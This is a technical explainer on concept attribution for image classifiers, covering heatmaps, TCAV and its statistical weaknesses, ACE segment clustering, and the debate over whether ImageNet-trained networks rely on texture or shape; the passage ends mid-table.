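# Concept attribution: finding the textures, parts and shapes behind an image classifier's decisions

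## Image classifiers, heatmaps and what counts as a concept

Concept attribution is a family of methods for explaining a neural network's output through properties that people can recognise, such as stripes, wheels or fur. The methods were developed around image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. For a picture labelled "police van", a concept attribution method might show that the tyres and the police logo raised the score for that class, and assign each a number. Concept attribution is part of explainable AI, the study of why models produce the outputs they do. The field's standard tool for images is the heatmap, which marks the pixels that mattered to a prediction. Concept attribution began largely as a response to what heatmaps leave out.

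### From pixels to a class score

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. It passes them through a series of layers, each computing new numbers from the ones before it. The intermediate numbers are called activations. The last layer produces one raw score for each class, called a logit, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. Training adjusts the network's weights until the correct class usually gets the highest score. The activations come to represent whatever patterns help with that, rather than features someone chose in advance.

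The sizes involved are easiest to see in ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, cut it near its end, where the activations for one picture form a table of 49 rows and 2,048 columns. Each row is a spatial position, one cell of a coarse 7-by-7 grid over the picture. Each column is a channel, a learned pattern whose strength the network computes at every position. The network then averages each channel over the 49 positions, a step that engineers call pooling, and this leaves 2,048 numbers. The logit for a class c is a weighted sum of those averages plus a constant:

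logit(c) = w(c) · z̄ + b(c)

Here z̄ is the list of averages, w(c) is the list of weights for the class, and b(c) is its constant. Shuffling the 49 rows would not change any logit, so any information about how the parts of an object fit together must already be in the rows themselves.

Concept methods cut the network at one layer and treat it as two functions. The encoder part h maps an image x to its activations, the head g maps activations to class scores, and the whole classifier is

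f(x) = g(h(x))

In the ResNet-50 example, h(x) is the whole table, and g is the averaging followed by the weighted sum. (The letters vary between papers, and some use g for the encoder part.) If the network is cut at that point, each channel's share of the logit is its average times its weight, which is simple enough to work out by hand. A cut at an earlier layer leaves more of the network inside g, and different rules for dividing up the logit can then give different answers. Many of these rules use the gradient, the list of rates at which a score would change if each input number or activation changed slightly.

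### What a heatmap leaves out

A heatmap shows which places in an image mattered to one prediction. It scores every pixel for importance and displays the scores as colours over the image. One way to get the scores is to cover a patch of the image with grey, run the network again and record how far the class score falls. Another is to take the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes this as a variant of the same idea with infinitely small changes.

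Knowing which regions of an image drove a classifier's decision may not be enough to explain it. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) report that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. An ordinary heatmap marks the regions that drove the score but does not show why they suggested a shovel. CRAFT, the researchers' concept method, traces the decision mainly to two concepts and marks where each one occurs. The researchers named one "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and the other "ski pants", which people tend to wear when they clear snow from a driveway. They suggest that the training pictures had probably never included an astronaut's trousers, and that ski pants were the closest match.

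The researchers supplied part of that persuasive account themselves. The method returns two directions, each a fixed mix of channels, and image crops in which each mix is strong. People looking at the crops came up with the names and the story about driveways. Changing the trousers in the photograph and running the network again would test the account more directly.

Correct predictions can be just as hard to explain from a heatmap. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, computed a heatmap for a bird that a network had identified as a northern flicker. The heatmap highlighted the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but did not show whether their colour or their shape had mattered. The concept analysis of the same prediction ranked the dotted texture of the plumage highest,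 which few readers would have guessed from the heatmap. In another of their examples, a network estimates age from faces. Its heatmap highlights the eye region for a small child, an adult of about 30 and someone over 60, but the concepts differ, with large irises and round eyes in the child and heavy wrinkles in the oldest face. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models* makes the same point about classifiers in general.

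In that 2026 paper on overhead images, the logits of different classes can be highly sensitive to the same area. When they are, a heatmap cannot explain why the classifier chose one class over another.

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, point out that "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" are separate questions, and that most heatmap methods address only the first, simpler one. Fur texture may separate the two breeds but be irrelevant to why the animal is classified as a dog and not a cat. Heatmaps that compare two classes reduce this ambiguity, but they still show only locations in the image.

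Heatmaps may also be inaccurate. In *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) cite work in which gradient heatmaps could stay the same after researchers randomised the network's weights. Yeh and colleagues describe a study in which heatmaps did little to help people work out what a network relied on. Better methods may fix the first problem, but Poeta and colleagues argue that a more robust heatmap would still be an explanation in pixels, which may mean little to non-experts.

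### What counts as a concept

Concepts are an alternative to pixels as the unit of explanation, but researchers have not agreed on what counts as one. Poeta and colleagues quote a definition that admits any abstraction, "such as a colour, an object, or even an idea". *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept by default as any notion that someone can describe in natural language. Yeh and colleagues define it within the network, as a vector that represents the activations of all the relevant inputs. For image classifiers, the term usually has the narrower meaning of a property that recurs across images and that people can recognise, such as a texture, an object part or a shape.

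Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, wrote that a precise definition is not easy and listed three requirements instead:

- **Meaningful.** An example of the concept makes sense on its own, as a patch of striped fur does and a single pixel may not, and different people give it similar meanings.
- **Coherent.** Examples of the concept look alike, and they look different from examples of other concepts.
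- **Important.** The concept's presence is necessary for correctly predicting the class.

They called the list a starting point, and it sets no threshold for how many people must agree on a meaning or how alike the examples must look. Importance is the most difficult of the three criteria. They illustrated it by saying that the object itself is necessary for predicting its class while the background colour is not. That is sensible as a description of the world, but a classifier can depend on surroundings, as the "dirt" in the shovel case suggests, so importance has to be measured on the network. The word "necessary" is also too strict if taken literally. A picture of a police van might keep its label after losing either the tyres or the logo, and neither would then count as important.

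In 2026 Kůr and colleagues formally defined a concept as a function c that takes any image and returns a number between 0 (the concept is absent) and 1 (it is present), with values in between for partial presence. A "wheel" function might return 1 for a bicycle seen from the side and 0.3 for a car whose wheels are mostly out of frame. To tie the concept to a network, they add a function e that works on the network's activations h(x), so that c(x) = e(h(x)). This notation covers methods that otherwise have little in common, and they use it to prove bounds on how well a set of concepts can reproduce a network's outputs.

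The definition is very permissive. It includes a function that returns 1 whenever the top left pixel is darker than the bottom right one, which hardly anyone would call a concept. Kůr and colleagues accept this, and write that the meaning of concepts needs separate evaluation. The definition also requires a value between 0 and 1, but many methods produce a coefficient with no upper limit for each concept, or a map of coefficients, one per position. They therefore split e into a probe, which extracts those numbers, and an activation function, which converts them into a value between 0 and 1. Their table of methods leaves the activation function blank for all five discovery methods, so someone still has to choose how strong a response must be before a wheel counts as present.

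### Who chooses the concept, and what the explanation covers

A person can supply a concept, or a method can discover it. To supply one, someone collects example images of, say, stripes, and a test such as TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures whether the score for a class is sensitive to stripes. Ghorbani and colleagues objected that the list of possible concepts is endless and that people may fail to pick the right ones. Someone trying to explain an astronaut classification, for example, would probably not think to collect pictures of ski pants. Discovery starts from the activations and needs no concept labels, but someone still has to look at each result and say what it is. Lee and colleagues warn that some results may have no clear interpretation.

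Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global explanation covers a whole class or model, although Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, call class-level explanations "semi-local". For example, the claim that snow-clearing clothes generally raise the score for "shovel" is global, while the claim that these trousers raised it in this photograph is local. Evidence for the global claim does not establish the local one, since a concept that matters for the class may be absent from a given picture. Achtibat and colleagues likewise criticise global methods for showing what a network has learned to encode but not which parts of the network were in use for a particular image.

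The methods described so far explain a trained network without changing it, which is called post-hoc explanation. The alternative is to build the network around concepts from the start. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of human-readable concepts from the image and then computes the class from that list alone, so a user can correct a wrong entry and get a new prediction. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 works on such models and describes their main weakness, which is that the list may omit something the task requires. The model then either loses accuracy or passes the missing information through the concepts in ways that make them harder to interpret.

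A counterfactual explanation is a small change to an input that would have changed the model's output. Ideally, according to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), it alters the input as little as possible. *FiRe* (2026) distinguishes concept attribution, which identifies the concepts associated with a prediction, from a counterfactual image, which shows the visual evidence that would need to change for the model to predict another class.

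### The working steps

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) reduces the main discovery methods to two steps, extracting concepts and scoring them. In practice, there is also work to do before extraction and after scoring.

To explain the class "shovel", a researcher first collects activations by running a set of images X through the encoder and stacking the results in a table A = h(X), with one row per image or image crop and one column per channel. For CRAFT, Fel and colleagues use every image that the network assigns to the class, rightly or wrongly, because using only correctly classified images would hide failures like the astronaut.

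The next step is to extract directions. A discovery method looks for a small number of directions that can rebuild the rows of the table when it adds them up in varying amounts:

A ≈ U Vᵀ

V is the dictionary, which is the set of concept directions. U holds the coefficients, which record how strongly each concept is present in each image. If a person has supplied the concept, this step instead fits a single direction to the labelled examples.

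The third step is scoring, which measures how much each concept changes the output for the class. Fel and colleagues treat this as the same problem that heatmaps address, with concepts in place of pixels, so gradients and occlusion can be used here too. The researcher then shows each concept to a person, typically as the image crops with the highest coefficients and a map of where the concept occurs, and the person names it.

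The last step is verification, which includes checking whether different people recognise the same thing in the crops and whether removing the concept changes the prediction by as much as its score implies. It also includes checking the rebuilt table, U Vᵀ, because the scores describe a classifier that runs on this table, and Kůr and colleagues point out that its predictions may differ from those of the original network.

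## Testing a concept that a person supplies

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV to answer questions such as whether stripes matter to the class "zebra". The analyst defines the concept with example pictures, so it does not have to be one of the network's classes or a label in its training data. For one of their tests, 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine were enough.

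### From example pictures to a score

The analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the encoder h, and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector (CAV) for "striped" is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side. It has one entry for every activation in the layer, and Kim's team scale it to length 1.

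The next step uses pictures of zebras. For each picture x, the analyst takes the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the activations, multiplies it by the CAV v entry by entry, and adds up the products:

S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v

Here g stands for the part of the head that computes the zebra logit. The result is a directional derivative, the rate at which the logit would change if the activations moved slightly in the striped direction. In a layer with only two activations, a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) and a gradient of (2, −1) give

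S = 2 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 0.4

so a step of 0.01 in the striped direction would raise the logit by about 0.004.

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. If five pictures have sensitivities of 0.8, 0.3, −0.1, 0.5 and 0.05, four of them are positive and the score is 0.8. Multiplying all five sensitivities by ten would not change the score, because only the signs count. So a score of 0.8 means that a step towards "striped" would raise the logit for 80% of the zebra pictures, perhaps by very little. It does not mean that stripes account for 80% of the logit. Kim and colleagues noted that a measure could also use the magnitudes, as other importance scores do.

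The choice of layer limits the values the score can take. At the end of ResNet-50, the logit is a weighted sum of channel averages, so its gradient with respect to that layer is the same for every picture. Every zebra picture then has the same sensitivity to stripes, and the score can only be 0 or 1. The score can fall between 0 and 1 only at an earlier layer, with some non-linear computation between that layer and the logit.

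### Ruling out chance

Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, including two random sets. To guard against meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a different batch of random pictures. A t-test then checks whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value they expect if the concept has no consistent effect. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, use a variant that measures this null value instead of assuming it. They train CAVs on random pictures alone and compare the concept's scores with the scores from those CAVs. The test removes some false leads, such as the high score that "dotted" received for zebras at one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier.

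The test is fairly easy to pass, though. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, 500 runs give a standard error of about 0.0045, so an average of 0.52 passes easily. The runs also share the same concept pictures, so if every striped example happens to be an animal, all 500 CAVs will point partly towards animals and the scores will be very similar.

Relative CAVs sharpen the comparison. The analyst contrasts striped pictures with dotted and meshed ones instead of random ones, so the classifier has to separate stripes from other textures. Kim's team used relative CAVs in many of their experiments. The score depends on the chosen alternatives, and "striped" can rank highest simply because the others were poor candidates.

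### What the first experiments found

Kim and colleagues tested GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used classifiers, and found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. For dumbbells, "arms" mattered more than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with an earlier observation that synthetic pictures made to strongly activate a network's dumbbell output tended to include an arm holding the weight. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender. The apron result is probably the most useful, since it points to a bias in the training pictures that is not visible from the class labels.

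The accuracy of the linear classifiers roughly shows where in the network a concept becomes available. Colours were easy to separate at every layer, while objects and people became easier in later layers. High accuracy shows that a layer contains the information, but the head may not use it, so TCAV also needs the gradient.

For a test with a known answer, the researchers built a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture. They trained four networks on versions with different amounts of caption noise. With no noise, every picture of a cab had the caption "cab". At 30% noise, a random word replaced the correct caption in about three pictures out of ten. A network could therefore learn to use the object, the caption or both. To find out which, the researchers removed the captions and measured accuracy again, expecting networks that relied on captions to do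 badly.

All four networks relied mainly on the picture to classify cabs, and the TCAV score for the image concept was high in all four. For cucumbers, both reliance on the picture and the score increased with caption noise. This is good evidence that TCAV can track what a network uses, but the conditions were favourable because there were only two candidate concepts, both known in advance and located in separate parts of the image.

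A study of heatmaps used the same networks and recruited 50 people online. Each participant saw pictures with their heatmaps and rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. Participants identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The study tested only heatmaps and did not measure how well people would have understood TCAV scores, although people often cite the result in favour of TCAV.

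In the last case, a network used photographs of the retina to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). At level 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors look for and low for an irrelevant one. At level 1, a type of aneurysm scored fairly high even though doctors associate it with level 2. The network often graded level 1 cases as level 2, and the doctor who reviewed the results wanted it to give that sign less weight. Too much weight on the aneurysms would explain the error, but the researchers did not report reducing the network's use of the sign and checking whether the grades improved.

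### Which pictures define the concept

A CAV depends on the pictures used to train it, which researchers call the probe dataset. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) measured this dependence in a network that classifies 365 kinds of scene. The researchers computed CAVs for 32 concepts twice, using two collections of labelled photographs called ADE20k and Pascal. Both sets of CAVs detected their concepts well, but the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly below zero for "rock".

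They suspect that the mix of pictures is responsible, since dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's photographs and 0.5% of ADE20k's. They advise using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, but admit that there are few labelled collections to choose from. They compared vectors, not TCAV scores. Two different vectors can produce the same signs, and so the same scores, but there is little reason to expect this at a similarity of 0.08.

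The choice of pictures *without* the concept also affects the CAV. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and sought CAVs for clinical signs such as irregular streaks. With random pictures as the negative set, the CAV classifiers were only 50 to 65% accurate. With pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to 60 to 75%, but signs with opposite meanings now often had the most similar CAVs. The CAV for "regular vascular structures", for instance, resembled only the one for "irregular vascular structures". The researchers suspect that this is because the two concepts shared a negative set. A direction that mostly separates pictures with vascular structures from pictures without them would produce this pattern.

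Nicolson's team concluded that none of the TCAV scores for medical signs in the melanoma case could be interpreted, although the scores alone gave no reason to doubt them. Irregular signs raised the score for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect, and many of the scores agreed across layers.

In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) considered what happens if someone deliberately exploits the freedom to choose the negative pictures. In a ResNet-18, they manipulated the CAV to raise or lower the sensitivities of chosen classes, and with them the TCAV scores. They present this as a worst case, but it is a reason to publish the negative pictures with the score and to repeat the analysis with a different set.

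### How to compute the direction

Even with well-chosen pictures, the linear classifier may give the wrong direction. It is trained to separate two groups, so it uses any feature that helps, including features unrelated to the concept. A direction that detects a concept well may therefore differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives a two-dimensional example. The model's gradient is (1, −1) and the true concept direction is (1, 1), so their dot product is zero and the concept has no effect. The CAV that a classifier learns tilts away from (1, 1) because of noise in the data, and the sensitivity becomes positive or negative depending on the angle of the noise. Because the gradient is the same everywhere in this model, even the slightest tilt moves the TCAV score to 0 or 1.

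Their alternative is to subtract the average activations of pictures without the concept from the average activations of pictures with it. They tested this on synthetic birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part such as the beak, so that an accurate network has to use that part. The difference of averages gave the most extreme score possible in all three networks, while CAVs from linear classifiers did so in only one. However, they measured only how far each score was from 0.5, so a score of 0, which would mean that the beak counts against its own class, would have rated as highly as a score of 1.

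Subtracting the averages is also fast. *FastCAV* (2025) uses a similar vector, the concept average minus the average of all the pictures, and reports that replacing TCAV's classifier with this calculation gives similar insights to the original method. If the two sets of pictures are equally large, this vector is exactly half the difference of averages. TCAV scores don't depend on the vector's length, so the two vectors then give identical scores.

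### Layers, neighbouring concepts and position

Analysts have to choose a layer, and the choice can change the conclusion. In a ResNet-50, Nicolson and colleagues could detect stripes with more than 96% accuracy at every layer they tested. Results at a late layer suggested that stripes raise the scores for "tiger" and "leopard", while results at earlier layers suggested no sensitivity. To measure how often layers disagree, they checked how many layers fell on the same side of the null value for each pair of class and concept, and converted the share into a number from 0 (an even split) to 1 (full agreement). The average over 6 classes and 16 concepts was 0.868. For 14% of the pairs it was 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

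Nicolson's team recommend testing several layers and treating disagreement between them as a reason for caution. *GCAV* (2025) proposes a single global CAV to represent a concept across layers. In the GoogLeNet results that motivated it, one layer gave every concept a high score for "zebra". The new scores vary much less, but that is expected of a method built to make layers agree. If an early layer encodes stripes as edges and a late one encodes them as animal coats, as Nicolson's team speculate, then removing the disagreement loses information about how the layers differ.

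Related concepts can also share a direction, which the researchers call entanglement. They trained networks on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes and controlled which properties occurred together. When triangles were the only red shapes, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" moved closer together, and when the two properties always occurred together, the CAVs became almost the same. They then tested the class "striped triangles" in the network trained on pictures where only triangles could be red. "Red" got a high TCAV score, although the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles and so probably did not depend on colour. The t-test does not detect entanglement, because an entangled direction can be perfectly repeatable.

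Comparing the CAVs of related concepts is a quick way to find ones that are correlated. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) goes further and makes correlated CAVs orthogonal (at right angles to each other). This seems reasonable when the overlap comes from the probe pictures. But if the network has learned "red" and "triangle" as nearly one thing, making their CAVs orthogonal would show the analyst a distinction that isn't in the network.

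Position causes a similar confusion. A CAV trained on pictures with stripes on the left can end up representing "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general. Nicolson and colleagues detect this by measuring how much of the CAV's length falls at each position of the activation grid. They also train such CAVs on purpose, to test whether a classifier depends on where a concept appears. For a class that required striped triangles on the left, CAVs for left-hand stripes scored high, while those for right-hand stripes often did not differ from chance. An ordinary CAV for "striped" would not have shown this difference.

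### Whether the score settles down

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) shows that, under mild assumptions, the variance of the CAV and of each sensitivity falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures sampled. Experiments on images, tables, text and models that combine images with text confirmed this. The variance of the TCAV score, however, often fell at first and then levelled off above zero.

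They attribute this to borderline pictures, whose true sensitivity is at or near zero. In the five-picture example above, the fifth sensitivity was 0.05. If a new batch of random pictures changed it to −0.05, the score would drop from 0.8 to 0.6, even though the sensitivity had barely changed. A better CAV eventually makes the sign of a small sensitivity stable, but if the true value is zero, the sign stays random no matter how many pictures are used.

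To get a stable direction, they recommend using the difference of averages and as many random pictures as possible. To get a stable score, they recommend splitting the random pictures into several modest batches, computing a score from each and averaging the scores, since the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of batches.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, dispute the second recommendation. Splitting the pictures makes each CAV noisier and pulls the expected score towards 0.5. They would rather use all the pictures for one CAV and replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one:

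score = average of Φ(S(x) / τ(x))

Here τ(x) is the standard deviation of the picture's sensitivity over repeated draws of the example pictures, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. If τ is 0.2 for all five pictures, the score is about 0.77, and it falls only to 0.73 if the fifth sensitivity changes from 0.05 to −0.05.

Under their assumptions, which include normally distributed noise, each term is the probability that the concept's true effect on that picture is positive. They also derive a flatter version that has the same average as the batch method and no more variance. Calibration improves on counting signs but does not remove the problem. For a picture whose true sensitivity is exactly zero, the calibrated value has a third of the sign count's variance, but it is still equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however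 many examples the analyst collects. Because the formula divides by the noise, it still measures confidence in the sign rather than the size of the effect. With enough data, a tiny positive effect and a large one both score close to 1.

### Whether concepts are simpler than classes, and how many people can use

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" assumes that the network recognises toilets and showers first. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether concepts are easier to learn than classes. They trained linear classifiers for the concepts in Broden, a labelled collection often used for this purpose, on the features of an existing network. They scored the classifiers by average precision, adjusted so that rare and common categories are comparable. The median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes that the concepts are supposed to explain. The bathroom class scored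 43.3%, toilet 39.9% and shower 18.8%.

They conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. That may be too strict. The scene network was trained to separate scenes, not objects, so some gap is unsurprising, and detecting showers can help a network even if the detection is unreliable. But if a linear classifier can barely find a concept in the activations, the concept's CAV is a poor basis for any claim about what the network uses.

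The same researchers tested how many concepts people can handle. In a study with 125 participants, some saw explanations made of 8, 16 or 32 weighted concepts, marked which concepts were present in a picture, and then guessed which of four classes the network had chosen. With 8 concepts, participants found 71.7% of those present and took a median of 17.4 seconds per picture. With 32, they found 56.8% and took 46.2 seconds. Their guesses about the network were right 63 to 65% of the time regardless of the number of concepts. Another group saw only example pictures from each class. They guessed correctly 60.0% of the time and took 11.6 seconds.

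The researchers recommend fewer than 32 concepts, mainly because 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 and only 6% chose 64. The recognition results suggest a lower number, since the largest drop came between 8 and 16. This is less of a problem for TCAV, because an analyst usually tests a handful of concepts at a time. A more worrying result is that participants who had correctly named concepts predicted the network's choice only slightly better than people who had example pictures and no concepts.

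## Clustering image segments, and the question of texture versus shape

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of. In 2019 Ghorbani and colleagues introduced ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which finds its own candidates. It cuts photographs of a class into pieces, groups the pieces that a network represents similarly, and gives each group a TCAV score. Many of the concepts it found were surfaces, such as animal skins and sports jerseys. That could mean that image classifiers rely on texture more than shape, or that a method built on small pieces has trouble finding anything else.

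### How ACE works

ACE starts with 50 training photographs of a class. An algorithm called SLIC divides each photograph into superpixels, connected patches of similar colour. ACE runs SLIC three times per photograph, producing 15, 50 and 80 segments, because large segments tend to capture whole objects while smaller ones tend to capture parts and textures. This gives 145 segments per photograph and 7,250 per class.

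The classifier accepts only full-size pictures, so ACE stretches each segment to that size without keeping its proportions and fills the area around it with grey before passing it through. Ghorbani's team used Inception-V3 and recorded the activations at a late layer, mixed_8. They chose that layer as a compromise, because earlier layers are better for comparing textures and colours and later ones for comparing objects.

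Next, the k-means algorithm sorts the segments into 25 clusters. It places 25 centres among the activations, assigns each segment to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its segments, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. ACE then keeps only the 40 segments closest to each centre.

Some clusters have nothing to do with the class. If one photograph of a police van contains a lot of grass, its grass segments may form a cluster of their own. Asphalt, by contrast, appears in almost every police van photograph. To separate the two cases, ACE keeps a cluster only if it meets at least one of these conditions:

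- its segments come from more than half of the photographs;
- they come from more than a quarter of the photographs, and there are more than 50 of them;
- there are more than 100 of them.

The size limits must apply to the clusters before trimming, since no trimmed cluster has more than 40 segments. ACE then uses the segments in each remaining cluster as the example pictures for a CAV, and ranks the clusters by their TCAV scores.

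### What ACE found in Inception-V3

Ghorbani's team applied ACE to 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. To check its importance rankings, they divided 1,000 new photographs from the same classes into segments and matched each segment to the most similar concept. When they removed the five most important concepts, the network misclassified more than 80% of the photographs it had previously got right. When they started with no concepts and added the top five, the network recovered about 80% of its original accuracy.

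These results support the ranking, but they are weaker evidence of what kind of property the network uses. The coarsest segmentation is meant to capture whole objects, so removing a top concept may remove most of the object, which would make almost any classifier fail.

The rankings for individual classes are more informative. For police vans, the lettering on the vehicle mattered and the asphalt did not, as most people would expect. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. The researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training photographs they checked for that class. For carousels, the lights mattered more than the seats.

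They also tested whether the network needs the concepts to be in the right places. For each class, they made 100 images by scattering examples of its four most important concepts at random on a blank image, then ran them through the network. It classified more than 80% of the images correctly for 20 classes, including zebras and ocean liners, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. These scores are far above chance, which is 0.1% for a random guess among 1,000 classes, though the paper gives it as 0.001%.

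So for some classes, a few loose pieces are enough for a correct prediction. The network may still be using shape, because the pieces can contain shapes such as the outline of a wheel. It may also use layout in ordinary photographs. Putting the same pieces on a blank image in their natural positions would help test this. If accuracy rose from 40% to 90%, for example, layout would clearly matter.

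### Problems with cutting and clustering

SLIC divides an image by colour and position without using the network, so its segments may not be meaningful units for the network, as *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) points out. The clustering then puts each segment in exactly one cluster, which Fel and colleagues list among ACE's limitations. For example, a segment that shows both a tyre and part of a police logo has to count as one or the other.

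Fel's team also worry about how much information ACE loses when it discards outliers. With 25 clusters of at most 40 segments, it keeps no more than 1,000 of the 7,250 segments, or about 14%. Many of the discarded segments are probably duplicates or meaningless, but some could show a rare property that explains an unusual error.

The remaining clusters are not always useful either. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three concepts with similarly high scores, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network treats them differently. Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2021, *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks*) ran ACE on 50 training images of ambulances, and most of the concepts it found were in the background. They therefore used a heatmap to restrict the search to regions that mattered for the class. This put the concepts on the vehicles, but any error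 in the heatmap carries over to the concepts.

Another problem is that resizing and filling produce pictures unlike anything in the training data. The grey area gives every segment a sharp outline, and the network may respond to that outline as well as to the contents. Resizing also removes information about scale. Ghorbani's team present this as an advantage when two car windows, one twice as large as the other, end up in the same cluster. In factory inspection it can be a serious problem, since a hole in a metal part may be normal at one size and a defect at another.

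Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, avoid resizing. They cut each image into square patches, keep the patches that a heatmap marks as important, and fill the frame with copies of each. A pinhole keeps its size this way, but the network's input becomes a regular grid of pinholes.

ACE also does poorly in a direct comparison with newer methods. *FACE* (2025), which introduces one of these methods, tested several on a ResNet-34 by adding and removing concepts in order of importance. ACE scored substantially lower than the methods based on matrix factorisation, which the next section describes. The researchers suspect that the segment boundaries contributed to ACE's low scores.

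### The early case for texture bias

When Ghorbani's team found that scattered pieces were often enough, they connected the result to two other studies from the same period. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a classifier that cannot use layout at all. Their BagNet is a modified ResNet-50 that looks at small square patches, scores each patch separately for every class, and averages the scores:

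logit(c) = average over all patches p of s(c, p)

Here s(c, p) is the evidence for class c in patch p. Rearranging the patches would not change the average. As Brendel and Bethge put it, five unconnected wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

BagNet's top five predictions included the correct class 87.6% of the time when it used patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the area of a standard 224-pixel image. A full ResNet-50 usually reaches about 93%. The most influential patches also revealed some odd shortcuts. For example, the network recognised tench, a large fish, partly by fingers against a greenish background, because people often hold the fish up for the camera.

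BagNets show that local patches contain enough information to classify most of ImageNet. Ordinary networks may work differently, so Brendel and Bethge looked for similarities between the two. When they scrambled photographs with an algorithm that roughly preserves local patterns but destroys the overall shape, the accuracy of VGG-16, an older classifier, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also masked patches separately and together to see whether the effect of one patch depended on the others. In VGG-16, patches more than 30 pixels apart interacted little, but they interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks.

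Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, put the two properties in direct competition. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. A standard ResNet-50 classified that picture as an Indian elephant. The experiment used 1,280 of these cue-conflict images in 16 categories, and measured shape bias as

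shape bias = n(shape) / (n(shape) + n(texture))

where n(shape) is the number of answers that match the shape and n(texture) the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither do not count. People had a shape bias of 95.9% and ResNet-50 had one of 22.1%.

The training data had a large effect. Geirhos's team repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on this set, Stylized-ImageNet, had a shape bias of 81%, so the tendency towards texture was not a fixed property of the architecture.

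### Later tests of the same claim

Much of the later criticism concerns the cue-conflict images. Style transfer covers the whole picture, including the background, with the texture, while the shape appears only once. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) replaced the backgrounds with white and then gradually restored them. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as the background returned.

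The texture images also contain shapes. For man-made objects, Geirhos's team often used images of many copies side by side, such as rows of bottles. These images fit the team's definition of texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, but a network that answers "bottle" may have recognised the outline of a single bottle.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed each property in turn instead of putting the properties in conflict. They used 800 photographs in 16 categories. To suppress overall shape, they cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, and to suppress local shape as well they used a 6-by-6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. The table shows how much of their original accuracy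 people and some of the networks kept.

| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture filter | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
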